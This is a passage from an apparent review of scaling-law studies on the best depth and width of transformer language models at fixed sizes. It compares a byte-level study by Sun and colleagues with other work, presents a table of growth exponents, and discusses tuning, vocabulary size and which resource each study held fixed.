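In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest search over shapes at fixed sizes, training transformers of 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters (N). The models read web text one byte at a time, so the vocabulary had only 256 entries. The best depth grew as N^0.46, which implies that the best width grew as about N^0.27.

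The observed best shape had 6 layers of width 60 at the smallest size and 40 layers of width 332 at the largest. Its aspect ratio rose from 10 to 40 at the second size, then fell unevenly to about 8 to 11 for models with at least 10 million parameters. Sun and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for width and depth, which gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.27 respectively. In the general formula, these make depth grow as N^0.48 and width as N^0.26, almost the same answer. Because the fitted floor was zero, the exponents are not comparable with the values near 1 from the Chinchilla runs, but both fits have depth growing faster than width.

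The small vocabulary may explain much of this result. Wies and colleagues argued in 2021 that width beyond the size of the vocabulary helps little, which would put the limit here at 256. Between 10 and 50 million parameters, the best width rose only from 212 to 332, while the best depth doubled from 20 to 40. A model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would not reach this limit at such a small size.

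The optimum is also very flat. At 20 million parameters, networks with 10, 24 and 64 layers had losses within 0.7 percent of each other, although their aspect ratios ranged from 42 down to 2.6. Many shapes had only one training run. The formula with a drifting best depth predicted losses at an unseen size slightly better than the one with separate terms, but was worse at picking the best shape.

### Tuning, model size and what each study held fixed

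The next table converts each result into growth with the number of parameters.

| Source | Parameters | Best width | Best depth | Change in best ratio with 1,000 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim, as claimed | 27 million to 6.9 billion | N^0.43 | N^0.15 | 6.7 times |
| Liu and colleagues, fitted exponents | up to 16 billion | N^0.36 | N^0.29 | 1.6 times |
| Liu and Gore, fixed exponents | up to 16 billion | N^0.33 | N^0.33 | none |
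| Sun and colleagues | 0.3 to 50 million | N^0.27 | N^0.46 | 0.27 times |

Tuning accounts for much of the disagreement about very deep models. The comparison with CompleteP suggests that better training would remove most of the penalty that Fahim and Karim found. But tuning does not fully explain the directions in the table, because Sun and colleagues also used one base learning rate, 0.0003, for every depth and width, and they found that depth should grow faster than width.

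The two sets of results also hardly overlap in model size, since Sun's largest model has about as many parameters as the smallest Chinchilla models. They could describe different parts of the same curve. On the line that Levine and colleagues fitted in 2020, the best ratio falls until about 38 million parameters and then rises. A power law fitted below that size should not be used to design a model a thousand times larger.

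The studies also held different things fixed. Sun and colleagues compared shapes with equal parameters, which slightly favors depth because deeper, narrower networks use more compute to compare queries with keys. At 20 million parameters and a context of 256 bytes, these comparisons add 13 percent to the compute of the 64-layer network and 5 percent to that of the 10-layer one. Fahim and Karim's clearest evidence that depth does harm came from adding layers at a fixed width, which also raises the parameter count. The Chinchilla fits hold nothing fixed and rely on an assumed formula to separate width from depth. Even with perfect tuning, the best shape would depend on which resource is limited, since the Gemstones models favored depth for a given number of operations and width for a given number of GPU-hours.
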